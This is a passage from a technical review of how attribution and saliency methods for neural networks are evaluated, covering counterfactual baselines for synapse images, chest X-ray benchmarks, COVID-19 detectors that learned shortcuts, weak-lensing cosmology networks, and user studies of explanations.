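A high score means that copying a small area was enough to change the classifier's prediction. The test resembles an insertion curve, but it starts from a realistic image of another class instead of a blank image. The hybrids should therefore be much closer to the training distribution than a photograph with grey pixels scattered over it, although the join between two images can still look unnatural.

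Eckstein and colleagues compared ordinary attributions with versions that used the counterfactual as the baseline. They also created artificial images whose classes followed known rules. In one set, the network had to classify images by whether the number of triangles was odd or even, and in another by which of three shapes was missing.

| Method | Synapses | Odd or even | Missing shape |
|---|---|---|---|
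| Integrated gradients, ordinary | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients, counterfactual | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| DeepLIFT, ordinary | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| DeepLIFT, counterfactual | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM, ordinary | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Grad-CAM, counterfactual | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Difference between the two images | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Random | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Ordinary Grad-CAM did worse than random on synapses, although it had passed the weight test by Adebayo and colleagues. The missing-shape results are also striking, because it is hard to mark something absent with an ordinary heatmap. When the counterfactual is the baseline, the two images differ where the shape would have been, so a method can give that area a high score.

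Much of the improvement comes from the counterfactuals rather than the attributions. On the artificial images, subtracting one image from the other did as well as integrated gradients or DeepLIFT. On synapses, subtraction scored 0.63, higher than any ordinary method. Eckstein and colleagues write that all their counterfactual versions outperformed every alternative on synapses, but the counterfactual version of Grad-CAM scored 0.62, slightly below subtraction. Counterfactual DeepLIFT scored 0.79, which is better evidence that an attribution can add something, because it picked out the differences that affected the classification.

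The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the ordinary methods. Suppose a model computes $f = x_1 + x_2$, the real image is $(5, 2)$ and the counterfactual is $(5, 0)$. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives scores of 5 and 2, so the test copies $x_1$ first, which doesn't change the prediction. With the counterfactual as the baseline, the scores are 0 and 2, so the test copies $x_2$ first, which restores the prediction. Both attributions are correct, but the second does better on the test because it describes the difference between the two classes, which is what the test measures and what a biologist studying synapses would want to know.

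Unlike the experts' approval of the clathrin scores, this test can clearly fail, as it did for Grad-CAM. One highlighted difference was a subtle change of brightness in the synaptic cleft, the gap between the two nerve cells. Swapping the highlighted parts changes the classifier's answer, which is direct evidence that the classifier responds to them. A biologist could investigate whether synapses that release different messengers really differ there.

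The swap doesn't show that the difference is related to the messenger. A cycle-GAN learns whatever distinguishes two sets of images. If one class came mostly from darker tissue slices, the counterfactuals would probably reproduce the darkness, and copying it back would change the prediction. Eckstein and colleagues accept that their method can identify only correlations between features and labels.

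The method can also miss redundant features. If either of two regions is enough for the classifier, copying one restores the prediction, so the smallest successful mask leaves out the other. The method requires a separate cycle-GAN for each pair of classes, or 15 for the six messengers, and it works only for classes that look fairly similar. Eckstein and colleagues discarded images that the cycle-GAN failed to convert, which they warn could bias the results.

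### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

In medical imaging, researchers more often compare a heatmap with an outline of the disease drawn by a radiologist. A common measure is intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both the heatmap and the outline}}{\text{area inside either}}.$$

To compute the intersection over union (IoU) between a heatmap and an outline, researchers first have to choose a cut-off that turns the heatmap into a region. If the outline covers 100 pixels and the region covers 400, including the whole outline, the IoU is 0.25. Grad-CAM's coarse grid can make the region too large, which lowers the IoU even when the heatmap marks the right place. An alternative is the hit rate, the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the outline.

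Neither measure tests the attribution alone. For the invented pneumonia network, there are four possibilities.

| The model relies on | The heatmap marks | Faithful? | Overlap with the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | Lung | Yes | High |
| Lung | Corner | No | None |
| Corner | Lung | No | High |
| Corner | Corner | Yes | None |

A heatmap may closely overlap the region a radiologist marked because the model and the heatmap are both right, or because both are wrong and their errors happen to produce a match. When overlap is low, the model, the heatmap or both differ from the radiologist's view, but the overlap alone doesn't show which. To tell these cases apart, researchers need independent evidence of what the model uses, such as how its output changes when they replace the region with one from another image.

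*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui et al., 2022) compared several saliency methods with radiologists' outlines of a range of chest conditions. It also measured how well other radiologists located the same conditions, which is a fairer standard than perfect overlap because experts don't draw identical outlines. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all of them did worse than the radiologists, especially on small or irregularly shaped findings. The heatmaps tended to match the outlines better when the model was more confident in its prediction, as we should expect if overlap depends partly on the model and not only on the attribution method.

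*Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) combined a test of overlap with three other tests, using chest X-rays of patients with pneumonia or pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung).

- Localization: does the heatmap match the diseased area?
- Weight randomization: does the heatmap change when random numbers replace the trained weights?
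- Repeatability: do two networks of the same design, trained separately, have similar heatmaps?
- Reproducibility: do networks of different designs have similar heatmaps?

Every method failed at least one of the four tests. The heatmaps were also worse at localization than networks trained specifically to find the diseased area, so a hospital that wants software to locate a collapsed lung should use a network built for the purpose. The comparison is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because those networks had learned from experts' markings and the classifiers behind the heatmaps had not.

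Poor repeatability is ambiguous too, because equally accurate networks can rely on different features. A doctor would still have good reason to worry, because retraining the software could change its explanation of a patient's scan without changing the diagnosis. Weight randomization is the only one of the four tests where failure clearly indicates a problem with the attribution method, subject to the objections by Binder and colleagues.

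### COVID-19 detectors that learned shortcuts

In 2020, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Images of infected patients were scarce, so they often took the positive images from one collection and the negative ones from another. A network could do well by recognising which collection an image came from. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated whether this had happened.

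Attribution heatmaps raised the suspicion because they highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of images and the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. Attribution methods can also highlight letters that the network ignores, so the heatmaps could not confirm the suspicion, and DeGrave and colleagues ran three other tests.

The researchers trained networks to convert COVID-negative images into positive ones and back, much as Eckstein and colleagues did with synapses. The converted images differed from the originals in the markers and borders as well as in the lungs, so these features distinguished the two collections. They also edited suspicious regions, such as by swapping the markers on two images, and checked whether the prediction changed. These edits test which features the network uses without relying on an attribution method.

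The most important test was to run the networks on X-rays from other hospitals. The networks had been almost perfect on held-out images from their original sources, which had the same shortcuts as the training images, but they did far worse on the new X-rays.

A fall in accuracy at a new hospital isn't enough to identify the cause, since the patients might have been less ill or the scanners different. The edits identified particular features that the networks used, and the external data showed that the networks as a whole could not be trusted elsewhere. Neither finding depended on the heatmaps being correct, although the researchers might have taken longer to choose which regions to edit without them.

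This case also shows that experts can be misled if they see only the plausible heatmaps. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, so a radiologist who saw a small selection could have approved the network. Checking for overlap with the lungs would have been a poor safeguard too, because a network can use real signs of disease and a shortcut together.

### Healthy versions of a scan as baselines

The more recent *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) uses counterfactual medical scans as baselines for methods such as integrated gradients. A black image is an odd way to represent the absence of disease, so the paper instead uses a generated version of the patient's own scan without the disease. The experiments cover chest X-rays, brain MRI and manometry, which measures pressure inside the body.

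If the generated scan is a good baseline, it should differ from the original mainly where the disease is. One way to check this is to divide the average change per pixel inside the experts' outline by the average change per pixel outside it.

| Generator | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 3.15 | 2.07 | 5.37 |
| Variational autoencoder | 3.21 | 1.70 | 3.55 |

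All the ratios are above 1, so the generators concentrated their changes in the diseased area. But the ratios compare average changes per pixel, and most of a scan lies outside the outline. If a disease covers 5% of a chest X-ray, a ratio of 2.07 means that only about 10% of the total change falls inside it. For brain MRI, with the same 5% coverage, a ratio of 5.37 gives about 22%. Much of the total score in a heatmap based on such a baseline could still fall on healthy tissue, depending on how strongly the model responds to the changes there.

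Adding noise to the generated scans made the attributions steadily worse on every quality measure in the paper. This suggests that the baseline's realism matters and that users should check it before interpreting the scores. Agreement with the outline has the same weakness here as in the earlier benchmarks, because a heatmap may match the disease better without describing the model better. Using a healthy version of the scan as the baseline directs attention to the disease by construction. If the generator leaves a printed hospital code unchanged, integrated gradients gives the code a score of zero, even if the classifier depends on it, because the code's pixels are the same in the scan and the baseline.

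A healthy baseline is therefore sensible for studying how the disease affected a prediction, but bad for finding shortcuts. For the COVID-19 detectors, the useful counterfactuals changed everything that distinguished the two collections, including the markers.

The 2025 results don't settle whether newer classifiers have fewer of these failures, because the experiments varied the baseline. Saporta et al. and Arun et al. tested convolutional networks, and their rankings of methods may not carry over to medical models based on transformers. But a newer design doesn't remove the cause of the COVID-19 failure. If the positive and negative images come from different places, a more capable network may get better at telling those places apart.

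## Comparing attributions with physics in cosmology

The COVID-19 detectors failed on X-rays from new hospitals, so researchers could tell something was wrong. Cosmologists can't run the same test, because nobody has a second universe with a known density of matter. They train their networks on simulated universes, where they set the density themselves, and hope to apply the networks to the real sky. But they have detailed expectations from physics about which parts of a map should carry information, and they can compare attributions with those.

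### What a lensing map shows

Mass bends light, so the matter between us and a distant galaxy slightly distorts the galaxy's image. Cosmologists measure the shapes of many galaxies to reconstruct how much mass lies in each direction, and the result is called a convergence map. The convergence, $\kappa$, is positive where there is more mass than average and negative where there is less. Clusters of galaxies appear as bright spots, and voids as wide dark areas.

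Cosmologists use the maps to estimate $\Omega_m$, the average density of matter as a fraction of the density that would make space flat, and $\sigma_8$, which measures how clumpy the matter is. In a map's power spectrum, the multipole $\ell$ labels the angular scale of the waves that make up the map. A wave with multipole $\ell$ is about $360°/\ell$ long, so $\ell = 1{,}000$ corresponds to 22 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) and $\ell = 10{,}000$ to 2.2 arcminutes.

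Zorrilla Matilla, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting deep learning models for weak lensing*, give the formula that connects the map to the matter behind it:

$$P_\kappa(\ell) = \frac{9H_0^4}{4c^4}\,\Omega_m^2 \int_0^{\chi_s} \left[\frac{\chi_s - \chi}{a\,\chi_s}\right]^2 P_\delta(\ell/\chi)\, d\chi.$$

Here $P_\delta$ is the power spectrum of matter in three dimensions, $\chi$ is distance, $\chi_s$ is the distance to the lensed galaxies, $H_0$ is today's expansion rate, $c$ is the speed of light, and $a$ is the size of the universe when the light passed, relative to today. $\Omega_m$ multiplies the power at every $\ell$, so every frequency band contains some information about $\Omega_m$. A physicist could therefore find a reason for a network to use almost any band.

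The power spectrum would be a complete summary of the map if the map were a Gaussian random field. But gravity makes the map non-Gaussian by pulling matter into clusters, and neural networks can pick up some of the information that the power spectrum misses.

### How a simulation could give away the answer

A simulation has limited resolution and follows a limited number of particles, each representing an enormous amount of matter. A network may learn patterns that come from these limits. Held-out maps from the same simulation contain the same patterns, just as X-rays from the same hospital all carried the same printed code, so high accuracy on those maps wouldn't reveal the problem.

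The simulations behind the TRIM study show how this could happen. Each has $1024^3$ particles in a box 512 Mpc/$h$ wide (a megaparsec, Mpc, is about 3.3 million light years, and $h$ is the expansion rate in standard units). Because the number of particles is fixed, each particle is heavier when $\Omega_m$ is higher. The particles' random positions make the map slightly grainy, and by the formula above the power of this grain grows roughly as $\Omega_m^2$. It would therefore be about four times as high in the study's densest universe ($\Omega_m = 0.416$) as in its emptiest ($\Omega_m = 0.202$). A network could use the grain to infer $\Omega_m$, even though real dark matter has no grain of this kind. The grain may be too weak to matter, but someone would have to measure its effect to find out.

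### The frequencies that TRIM picked out

Singh and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, to predict $\Omega_m$. They used 100,000 maps from ten universes in the MassiveNuS simulations, which vary the mass of neutrinos and the strength of the initial fluctuations as well as $\Omega_m$. Each map had 256 × 256 pixels, each 0.8 arcminutes wide. On 10,000 test maps, the network accounted for 92% of the variation in $\Omega_m$ ($R^2 = 0.92$).

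They then used TRIM with CD to score frequency bands 2,700 multipoles wide, and divided each score by the predicted $\Omega_m$. Importance peaked around $\ell = 10^4$ and fell at higher frequencies. In universes with a higher $\Omega_m$, the scales near the peak contributed more and the other scales became relatively unimportant.

Their physical explanation is that the network concentrates on the most informative part of the power spectrum. Only a few long waves fit into a map, so their strength varies by chance from map to map. Very short waves are weak because the simulation can't resolve them. The best information should lie in between. Singh and colleagues add that scales near $\ell = 10^4$ seem to correspond to galaxy clusters, which are very sensitive to $\Omega_m$. They suggest that when $\Omega_m$ is low, the network uses some other information that isn't confined to one scale.

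The argument about chance variation is sound for maps without noise. A map of this size has about 1,000 independent waves below $\ell = 2{,}700$ and about 7,600 in a band of the same width around $\ell = 10{,}000$, so their average strength is easier to measure in the higher band.

The accuracy of 0.92 is less reassuring than it looks. The network only had to tell ten values of $\Omega_m$ apart. MassiveNuS has one simulation for each of its 101 universes, so all 10,000 maps of a universe seem to come from the same simulated box. If the test maps came from the same ten boxes as the training maps, the network could have done well by recognising the box. Holding out whole universes would have been a harder test.

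### Physics or an artifact of resolution

The shortest wave that a grid of pixels can represent is two pixels long. With pixels of 0.8 arcminutes, the limit is

$$\ell_{\max} = \frac{360 \times 60}{2 \times 0.8} = 13{,}500.$$

At $\ell = 10^4$, a wave is only 2.7 pixels long, and the peak is little more than one band's width from the limit. If each pixel holds the average of the mass inside it, this averaging alone removes almost 40% of the power of such a wave when it runs along the rows of the grid. Halfway to the lensed galaxies, the wave is about 0.7 Mpc/$h$ long, which is not much more than the average distance of 0.5 Mpc/$h$ between the simulation's particles. The particles are much closer together inside clusters, so the simulation can still contain real structure at this scale, but its accuracy is most in doubt here.

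The explanation by Singh and colleagues predicts a peak just below the scales where the simulation loses power. But a network that relied on an artifact of limited resolution would probably produce a peak in much the same place, so we can't tell from the peak's location which explanation is right.

Part of the peak may also come from the number of waves in each band. A band around $\ell = 10{,}000$ has about seven times as many waves as the lowest band. If every wave contributed equally to the prediction, the scores would rise in proportion to $\ell$ up to 13,500 and then fall, because beyond that only the corners of the square grid of frequencies contain waves. Dividing the scores by the predicted $\Omega_m$ doesn't correct for this. Universes with more matter also have stronger structure at small scales, and CD may give those scales higher scores for that reason alone, as it could with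 the peaks of the clathrin traces.

The scores also don't show how the network uses a band. A cluster is a compact bright spot, which requires waves of many lengths to line up at one point. Randomly shifting the waves would destroy the cluster but leave the power spectrum unchanged. The network might use the strength of the waves, as the explanation assumes, or the way they line up, and the band could have the same score either way. Running the network on maps with the waves randomly shifted would help show which it uses, although these maps would look unlike its training data.

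Singh and colleagues don't mention adding any noise, which matters a great deal at these scales. Galaxies aren't perfectly round to begin with, and their own shapes add random noise to the map. Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues give its size in each pixel as

$$\sigma_n = \frac{\sigma_\epsilon}{\sqrt{2\, n_g A}},$$

where $\sigma_\epsilon$ is the typical ellipticity of a galaxy, $n_g$ is the number of galaxies per square arcminute and $A$ is the area of the pixel. With their values of 0.4 and 30, the noise in a 0.8-arcminute pixel would be about 0.065. In their own maps, which they smoothed, the lensing signal typically varies by only about 0.012. The noise is equally strong at every frequency, but the signal in each wave gets weaker towards small scales, so noise would probably swamp the band around $\ell = 10^4$ first. It is also easy to simulate, since it can be approximated as a Gaussian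 random field, according to the review *Machine-learning applications for weak-lensing cosmology* (2026). A network trained on noisy maps might well have its peak at larger scales, and cosmologists would need an attribution for that network before using it on a real survey.

Two experiments could settle most of this. One tests whether the network relies on the band at all. Take the waves around $\ell = 10^4$ from a map with a high $\Omega_m$ and put them into a map with a low one. If the prediction hardly moves, the attribution is probably wrong. (The swap also disturbs how the waves line up, so swapping the band between two maps with the same $\Omega_m$ is a useful control.)

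The other test is whether the pattern is physical. Researchers can rerun the simulations from the same starting conditions, with eight times as many particles or a different simulation code, and apply the original network without retraining it. Real structure should stay roughly the same, but with more particles the grain would have only an eighth of its former power. If the network's predictions become much worse, it was relying on something specific to the first set of simulations. Filtering out the small scales can't distinguish physics from an artifact, because it removes both.

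More recent studies have partly carried out the first kind of test. *Interpretability of deep-learning methods applied to large-scale structure surveys* (2025) removed certain scales from simulated lensing maps and found that scales below 10 Mpc/$h$ alone gave slightly worse performance than the full maps. This matches TRIM's finding that small scales are informative. But 10 Mpc/$h$ is about 14 times the wavelength at TRIM's peak, so the result doesn't show that the information is near $\ell = 10^4$.

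*Interpreting Cosmological Information from Neural Networks in the Hydrodynamic Universe* (2025) combines attributions with a similar procedure. It cuts particular scales or densities out of maps of matter from the CAMELS simulations, trains networks on the resulting maps, and measures how well they still predict $\Omega_m$ and $\sigma_8$. It also computes saliency maps, integrated gradients and a version of SHAP. This is a good design because the results of the cuts can contradict the attributions. But the cuts share a weakness with ROAR, since each one requires training a new network.

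### Saliency maps with and without noise

Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues asked which pixels matter, rather than which frequencies. Their network has 18 convolutional layers and predicts both $\Omega_m$ and $\sigma_8$. They used 512 maps from each of 101 universes and kept 30% of the maps for testing. They trained the network once on maps without noise and once on maps with noise.

Before computing any heatmaps, they checked that the network's output contained information missing from the standard statistics. They combined the power spectrum with counts of bright peaks and with Minkowski functionals, which describe the area, boundary and connectedness of the regions above a given brightness. Adding the network's output to this combination shrank the area of plausible values for the two parameters by about 20%, with or without noise. Compared with the power spectrum alone, the area shrank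 by 93% without noise and 64–70% with it. This network therefore uses much more than the power spectrum, so it is risky to assume that the TRIM network used only the power spectrum.

Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues tried seven saliency methods: gradient, gradient times input, Guided Backpropagation, Deconvnet (a similar method that runs the network's layers in reverse), deep Taylor decomposition, and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. Some heatmaps highlighted the bright peaks, while those from the two gradient methods highlighted dark areas. To choose between the methods, they used Adebayo and colleagues' weight test, which measures the rank correlation between heatmaps from the trained network and from one with random weights.

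| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.001 |
| Gradient times input | −0.000 |
| Relevance propagation, ε version | −0.004 |
| Guided Backpropagation | −0.025 |
| Relevance propagation, αβ version | 0.173 |
| Deconvnet | −0.675 |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | 0.989 |

Deep Taylor decomposition clearly deserved to fail, because its heatmap was nearly the same for a network that had learned nothing. Other methods failed over negligible correlations, because Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues rejected every method with a statistically significant correlation, and in a map with 262,144 pixels even −0.004 is significant. The ε version of relevance propagation is almost the same calculation as gradient times input here, yet one failed and the other passed.

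They conclude that the gradient methods are "safe to use" for finding which features the network learned. That is too strong, because noise would pass this test too. They also tested the heatmaps with their signs but measured importance by squaring the scores, which removes the signs. Gradient times input does much worse on the weight test without its signs.

The shares of total importance, measured by the squared scores, were as follows. ($\sigma_\kappa$ is the typical variation of the convergence in a map.)

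| Pixels | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise, $\kappa$ below 0 | 86% | 83% |
| With noise, $\kappa$ below 0 | 13% | 2% |
| With noise, $\kappa$ above $3\sigma_\kappa$ | 36% | 68% |

The paper's abstract gives 69%, but the main text gives 83%. Without noise, the network seems to rely on regions with less matter than average, but with noise it relies mostly on bright regions. Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues explain that noise hides the details of the dark regions, while a massive cluster still stands out. Even after smoothing, the noise in their maps is slightly stronger than the signal.

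The gradient figure of 36% is the more convincing evidence for bright peaks. If the convergence followed a normal distribution and the gradient were the same everywhere, pixels above $3\sigma_\kappa$ would get 0.13% of the importance by the gradient method but 1.5% by gradient times input, because multiplying by the input gives extreme values more weight. This effect explains part of the gap between 36% and 68%, but 36% itself is far too high to explain in this way.

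Some evidence for the change also doesn't depend on attributions. With noise, the network's predictions correlated more strongly with the number of high peaks in a map, although the correlation stayed below 0.4. *Interpretability of deep-learning methods applied to large-scale structure surveys* also found that regions of middling convergence contained little information on their own compared with regions of low or high convergence.

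The change matters when these networks are applied to real data. Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues trained theirs on simulations that contain only dark matter. Gas and stars affect dense regions more than voids, and they are hard to simulate accurately. A network that relies on bright peaks therefore uses the part of the map where the simulations are least complete. Even if an attribution is faithful and the feature has nothing to do with pixels or particles, the network could still be wrong about the real universe.

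### Whether the two studies conflict

For maps without noise, Singh and colleagues point to galaxy clusters, while Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues point to regions with little matter. The studies differ in almost every respect, so these findings do not necessarily contradict each other.

| | TRIM study | Saliency study |
|---|---|---|
| Universes | 10 | 101 |
| Maps per universe | 10,000 | 512 |
| Pixel size | 0.8 arcminutes | 0.41 arcminutes |
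| Smoothing | None mentioned | Gaussian, 1 arcminute |
| Noise | None mentioned | Without and with |
| Predicts | $\Omega_m$ | $\Omega_m$ and $\sigma_8$ |
| Scores | Frequency bands | Pixels, grouped by convergence |
| Attribution | CD | Gradient, gradient times input |

The smoothing is probably the most important difference. A Gaussian blur of width $\theta$, in radians, multiplies the power at each scale by $e^{-\ell^2\theta^2}$. For 1 arcminute and $\ell = 10^4$, that leaves about 0.02% of the power. The scales that TRIM found most important are almost absent from the maps in the saliency study, so that study's network could hardly have relied on them.

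The two kinds of score also measure different things. A frequency band covers the whole map, including clusters and voids, so its score doesn't show where in the map the information is. Singh and colleagues inferred the role of clusters from the scale alone. Ha and colleagues later distilled a lensing network into a simple model that counts bright peaks. This model fits that inference, but it was also developed on simulated maps. Someone would have to run both methods on one network to find out whether the studies really disagree. They could also test TRIM on the network trained on smoothed maps, where its peak should move to a much lower $\ell$.

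### Voids and clusters as features

Cosmologists usually think in terms of structures, not single pixels or frequency bands. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, worked with cosmologists on a model that divides a map into groups of pixels and bases its prediction on them:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\, h(g_i \odot x).$$

Each mask $g_i$ keeps 20% of the map and sets the rest to zero. An existing network $h$ makes a prediction from what is left, and the model's output is the sum of up to 20 of these predictions, weighted by $c_i$. The model learns the masks and the weights, while $h$ stays fixed. Because the output is exactly this sum, we know how much the part of the map kept by each mask contributed, without relying on a separate attribution method that could be wrong.

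For lensing maps, $h$ was a network of the type that Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues studied, and the maps came from a different set of simulations, CosmoGridV1. You and colleagues counted pixels below the average density as void and pixels more than three standard deviations above it as cluster. Voids had an average weight of 50.7% in predictions of $\Omega_m$ and 41.5% in predictions of $\sigma_8$, compared with 34.0% and 28.5% for clusters. Many voids had a weight of 100%, meaning the model used nothing else. You and colleagues note that this agrees with the earlier finding for maps with little noise.

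Getting a similar result from different simulations makes an artifact of one set less likely. But the result describes a new, less accurate model, with a mean squared error of 0.025, compared with 0.009 for the original network on full maps. The original network may use relationships between distant parts of a map that no group of 20% contains. The sum is also transparent only down to the level of groups, since $h$ is still a deep network. In addition, $h$ now has to process maps that are mostly blank.

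The size of the groups may favour voids. In any set of numbers, at most 10% can be more than three standard deviations above the average. If the standard deviation is that of the map itself, at most half of a group containing 20% of the pixels can therefore be cluster, while the whole group can easily be void. You et al. raise a related doubt: voids cover much more of the sky than clusters, so it may be unsurprising that they predict better. They also say that the results might change once the maps include noise, and the saliency study is a good reason to expect this.

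*The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, measures whether groups of features match what experts recognise. It covers six datasets, including lensing maps. For the maps, a group's score is its purity (whether it is all void or all cluster) multiplied by the fraction of its pixels that belong to a void or a cluster. A map's score is the average of its pixels' group scores, with 0 for any pixel that isn't in a group.

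| Way of forming groups | Score on lensing maps |
|---|---|
| Watershed, which treats brightness as height | 0.559 |
| Square patches | 0.556 |
| Archipelago | 0.554 |
| Random pixels | 0.551 |
| The whole map as one group | 0.548 |
| CRAFT, which looks for learned concepts | 0.400 |

Random pixels do about as well as the best method. Jin and colleagues note that the methods perform similarly and suggest that this is because lensing maps aren't natural images. The way the score is calculated is probably another reason. Suppose that 60% of a map's pixels count as void, 1% as cluster and 39% as neither, and that purity is one minus the entropy, in bits, of the split between void and cluster pixels. A random group with the same mixture has a purity of about 0.88. Multiplying this by 0.61, the share of pixels that are void or cluster, gives about 0.54, which is close to the scores in the table.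 The calculation doesn't require the pixels to be next to each other, although a void is by definition a large connected region. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method has found structures a cosmologist would recognise.

### Reading the whole map without an attribution

Some cosmologists now avoid the problem by building networks whose features have a physical meaning. *C3NN-SBI* (2026) uses a network designed to compute N-point statistics, which measure how the values at two, three or more points in a map vary together. The two-point statistic contains the same information as the power spectrum. Researchers can compare how much the two-point and higher-order statistics contribute. In one test, the network had to distinguish Gaussian maps from lognormal ones. The two kinds of map differ in their higher-order statistics, so part of the answer was known in advance,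 and those statistics significantly improved the network's performance. This design leaves less for an attribution method to explain, but it also limits what the network can use, so it could miss information that an ordinary network would find.

Another approach is field-level inference, which compares the full observed map with simulated maps instead of reducing it to a power spectrum. *Towards Practical Field-Level Inference for Weak Lensing* (Omori, Zeghal and colleagues, 2026) compares an explicit method, which calculates how probable a map is under a physical model, with an implicit one, which learns the relationship from simulations. Their estimates matched closely, and both methods extracted significantly more information than the power spectrum, especially when a more detailed model of gravity included small scales.

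This makes it more plausible that a network could have a good physical reason to use small scales. It also gives researchers a benchmark. If a network extracts more information than the explicit calculation finds in the same maps, it is either wrong or using something outside the physical model. But both approaches used maps generated by the same code, so if that code misrepresents small scales, the two estimates can agree and still be wrong about the sky.

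## Experiments with people who use attributions

An attribution can agree with physics or biology and still not help the person reading it. To test whether it helps, researchers give people a task, show attributions to only some of them, and compare how well the two groups do. No automatic test can replace these experiments, because the result depends on what people notice and how they react.

However, a study of this kind can't establish that an attribution is faithful. Suppose doctors read 70 of 100 X-rays correctly, and an AI system reads 80 correctly. A meaningless heatmap that persuaded the doctors to accept all the system's answers would raise their score to 80. A faithful heatmap, on the other hand, may lead a doctor to reject a correct diagnosis. This could happen if the invented pneumonia network bases its diagnosis on the printed code and the heatmap marks that corner of the image.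 A study needs a group that sees the AI's answers without attributions to separate the effects of the two. It should also report separately on the cases where the AI was wrong.

### Choosing the better of two networks

Singh and colleagues tested whether ACD, their hierarchy of feature groups, helps people tell a good network from a worse one, which they made by randomly permuting some of the good network's weights. The subjects were 11 graduate students at the researchers' own university, all of whom had taken a machine learning class.

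Each question showed attributions from both networks for the same two inputs. One network was right about the first input and the other about the second, so students couldn't pick the network with the correct answer. They answered three questions for each of four methods on each of three datasets, 36 in total.

| | Film reviews | Digits | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights randomized | 25% | 25% | 0.8% |
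| Accuracy of the good network | 85.8% | 97.7% | 42.8% |
| Accuracy of the damaged network | 79.8% | 79.6% | 32.3% |
| Students' choices | Better than guessing only with ACD and CD | Similar with all methods | Better than guessing only with ACD |
| ACD's lead | Significant over integrated gradients and occlusion, but not CD | None | Not significant (p between 0.07 and 0.15) |

The results on film reviews give no clear evidence that the hierarchy added anything to plain CD scores, and the ImageNet result is only suggestive. Singh and colleagues repeat in the 2021 chapter that ACD did substantially better than the other methods on ImageNet, but they leave out the p-values.

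Each method had only 33 answers per dataset, and at least 22 would have to be right to rule out guessing by a one-sided test at the 5% level. All 11 students judged the same three pairs of inputs, so one unusually revealing pair could have swayed them all. The researchers had chosen the inputs to maximize disagreement between the networks, which makes the inputs less typical.

Using damaged networks is an even bigger limitation. Scrambling weights at random may produce disordered attributions that students can recognize as a sign of damage. But the pneumonia network's training worked as intended and taught it the wrong thing, and its attributions might look tidy.

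The students also ranked the four methods by how much each made them trust the good network. ACD's average rank on ImageNet photographs was 3.5 out of 4. (The paper treats higher ranks as better, but the survey told students to give the most trustworthy method a 1, so the researchers presumably reversed the scale.) ACD ranked significantly higher than every other method on photographs and film reviews, but on digits it significantly beat only occlusion. All the predictions in this part were correct, so the ranking doesn't show whether ACD would also have made students trust wrong predictions.

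### Rejecting faulty networks

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) used more realistic faults. They asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, the classifier's labels, and heatmaps made with gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They then rated whether the classifier was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

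One condition had no fault. The other four were:

- a network whose last layer had random weights;
- a network trained on random labels;
- a normal network shown breeds that were not in its training data;
- a network trained on pictures where the background gave away the breed, with every beagle in a canyon, for example.

People firmly rejected the first three, but mostly because the labels were wrong. They rarely gave the heatmaps as their reason. The background network is a better test of attributions, because the testers saw it on pictures with the same backgrounds, where its labels were probably right. These were the average ratings:

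| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal network | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Background network | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models when using attributions. That seems too strong for gradients and SmoothGrad, where people rated the faulty network more than 1.5 points lower than the normal one. With every method, most people also said that the heatmap hadn't highlighted the part of the picture they expected. Integrated gradients didn't help, since people rated the faulty network slightly higher than the normal one.

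This study had no group without heatmaps, so the low ratings may partly reflect how odd the pictures looked. The later study of 200 people by Adebayo and colleagues included such a group. People who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps rated the network with a shortcut one point lower than those who saw only predictions. They didn't rate the normal network lower. Its median rating was 4 with heatmaps, compared with 4 without them, or 3 if people had a warning about shortcuts. The heatmaps therefore seem to have raised doubts specifically about the faulty network.

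People may also find heatmaps unusually easy to ignore when the task involves dog breeds. The researchers point out that people might rely less on the labels in a field where they have no expertise.

### Predicting what a model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output for a new input, and researchers call a model simulatable if people can do this. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, collected 2,166 predictions of two models' outputs from 32 undergraduates. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a table of personal facts whether someone earned over $50,000 a year.

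One of their two tests had four steps:

1. Students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In the other test, students saw an input and the model's prediction, then guessed what the model would predict for an edited version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction, then with one. The model was wrong about half of the original inputs, so students couldn't succeed just by working out the true label.

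LIME raised students' accuracy on the income data by 11.25 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of 8.83 points. On film reviews, the gain was only 0.99 points, with a margin of 9.58. When Hase and Bansal combined the two tests, none of the other four kinds of explanation clearly helped on either dataset. However, explanations based on similar examples improved students' predictions of the effect of edits by 9.53 points.

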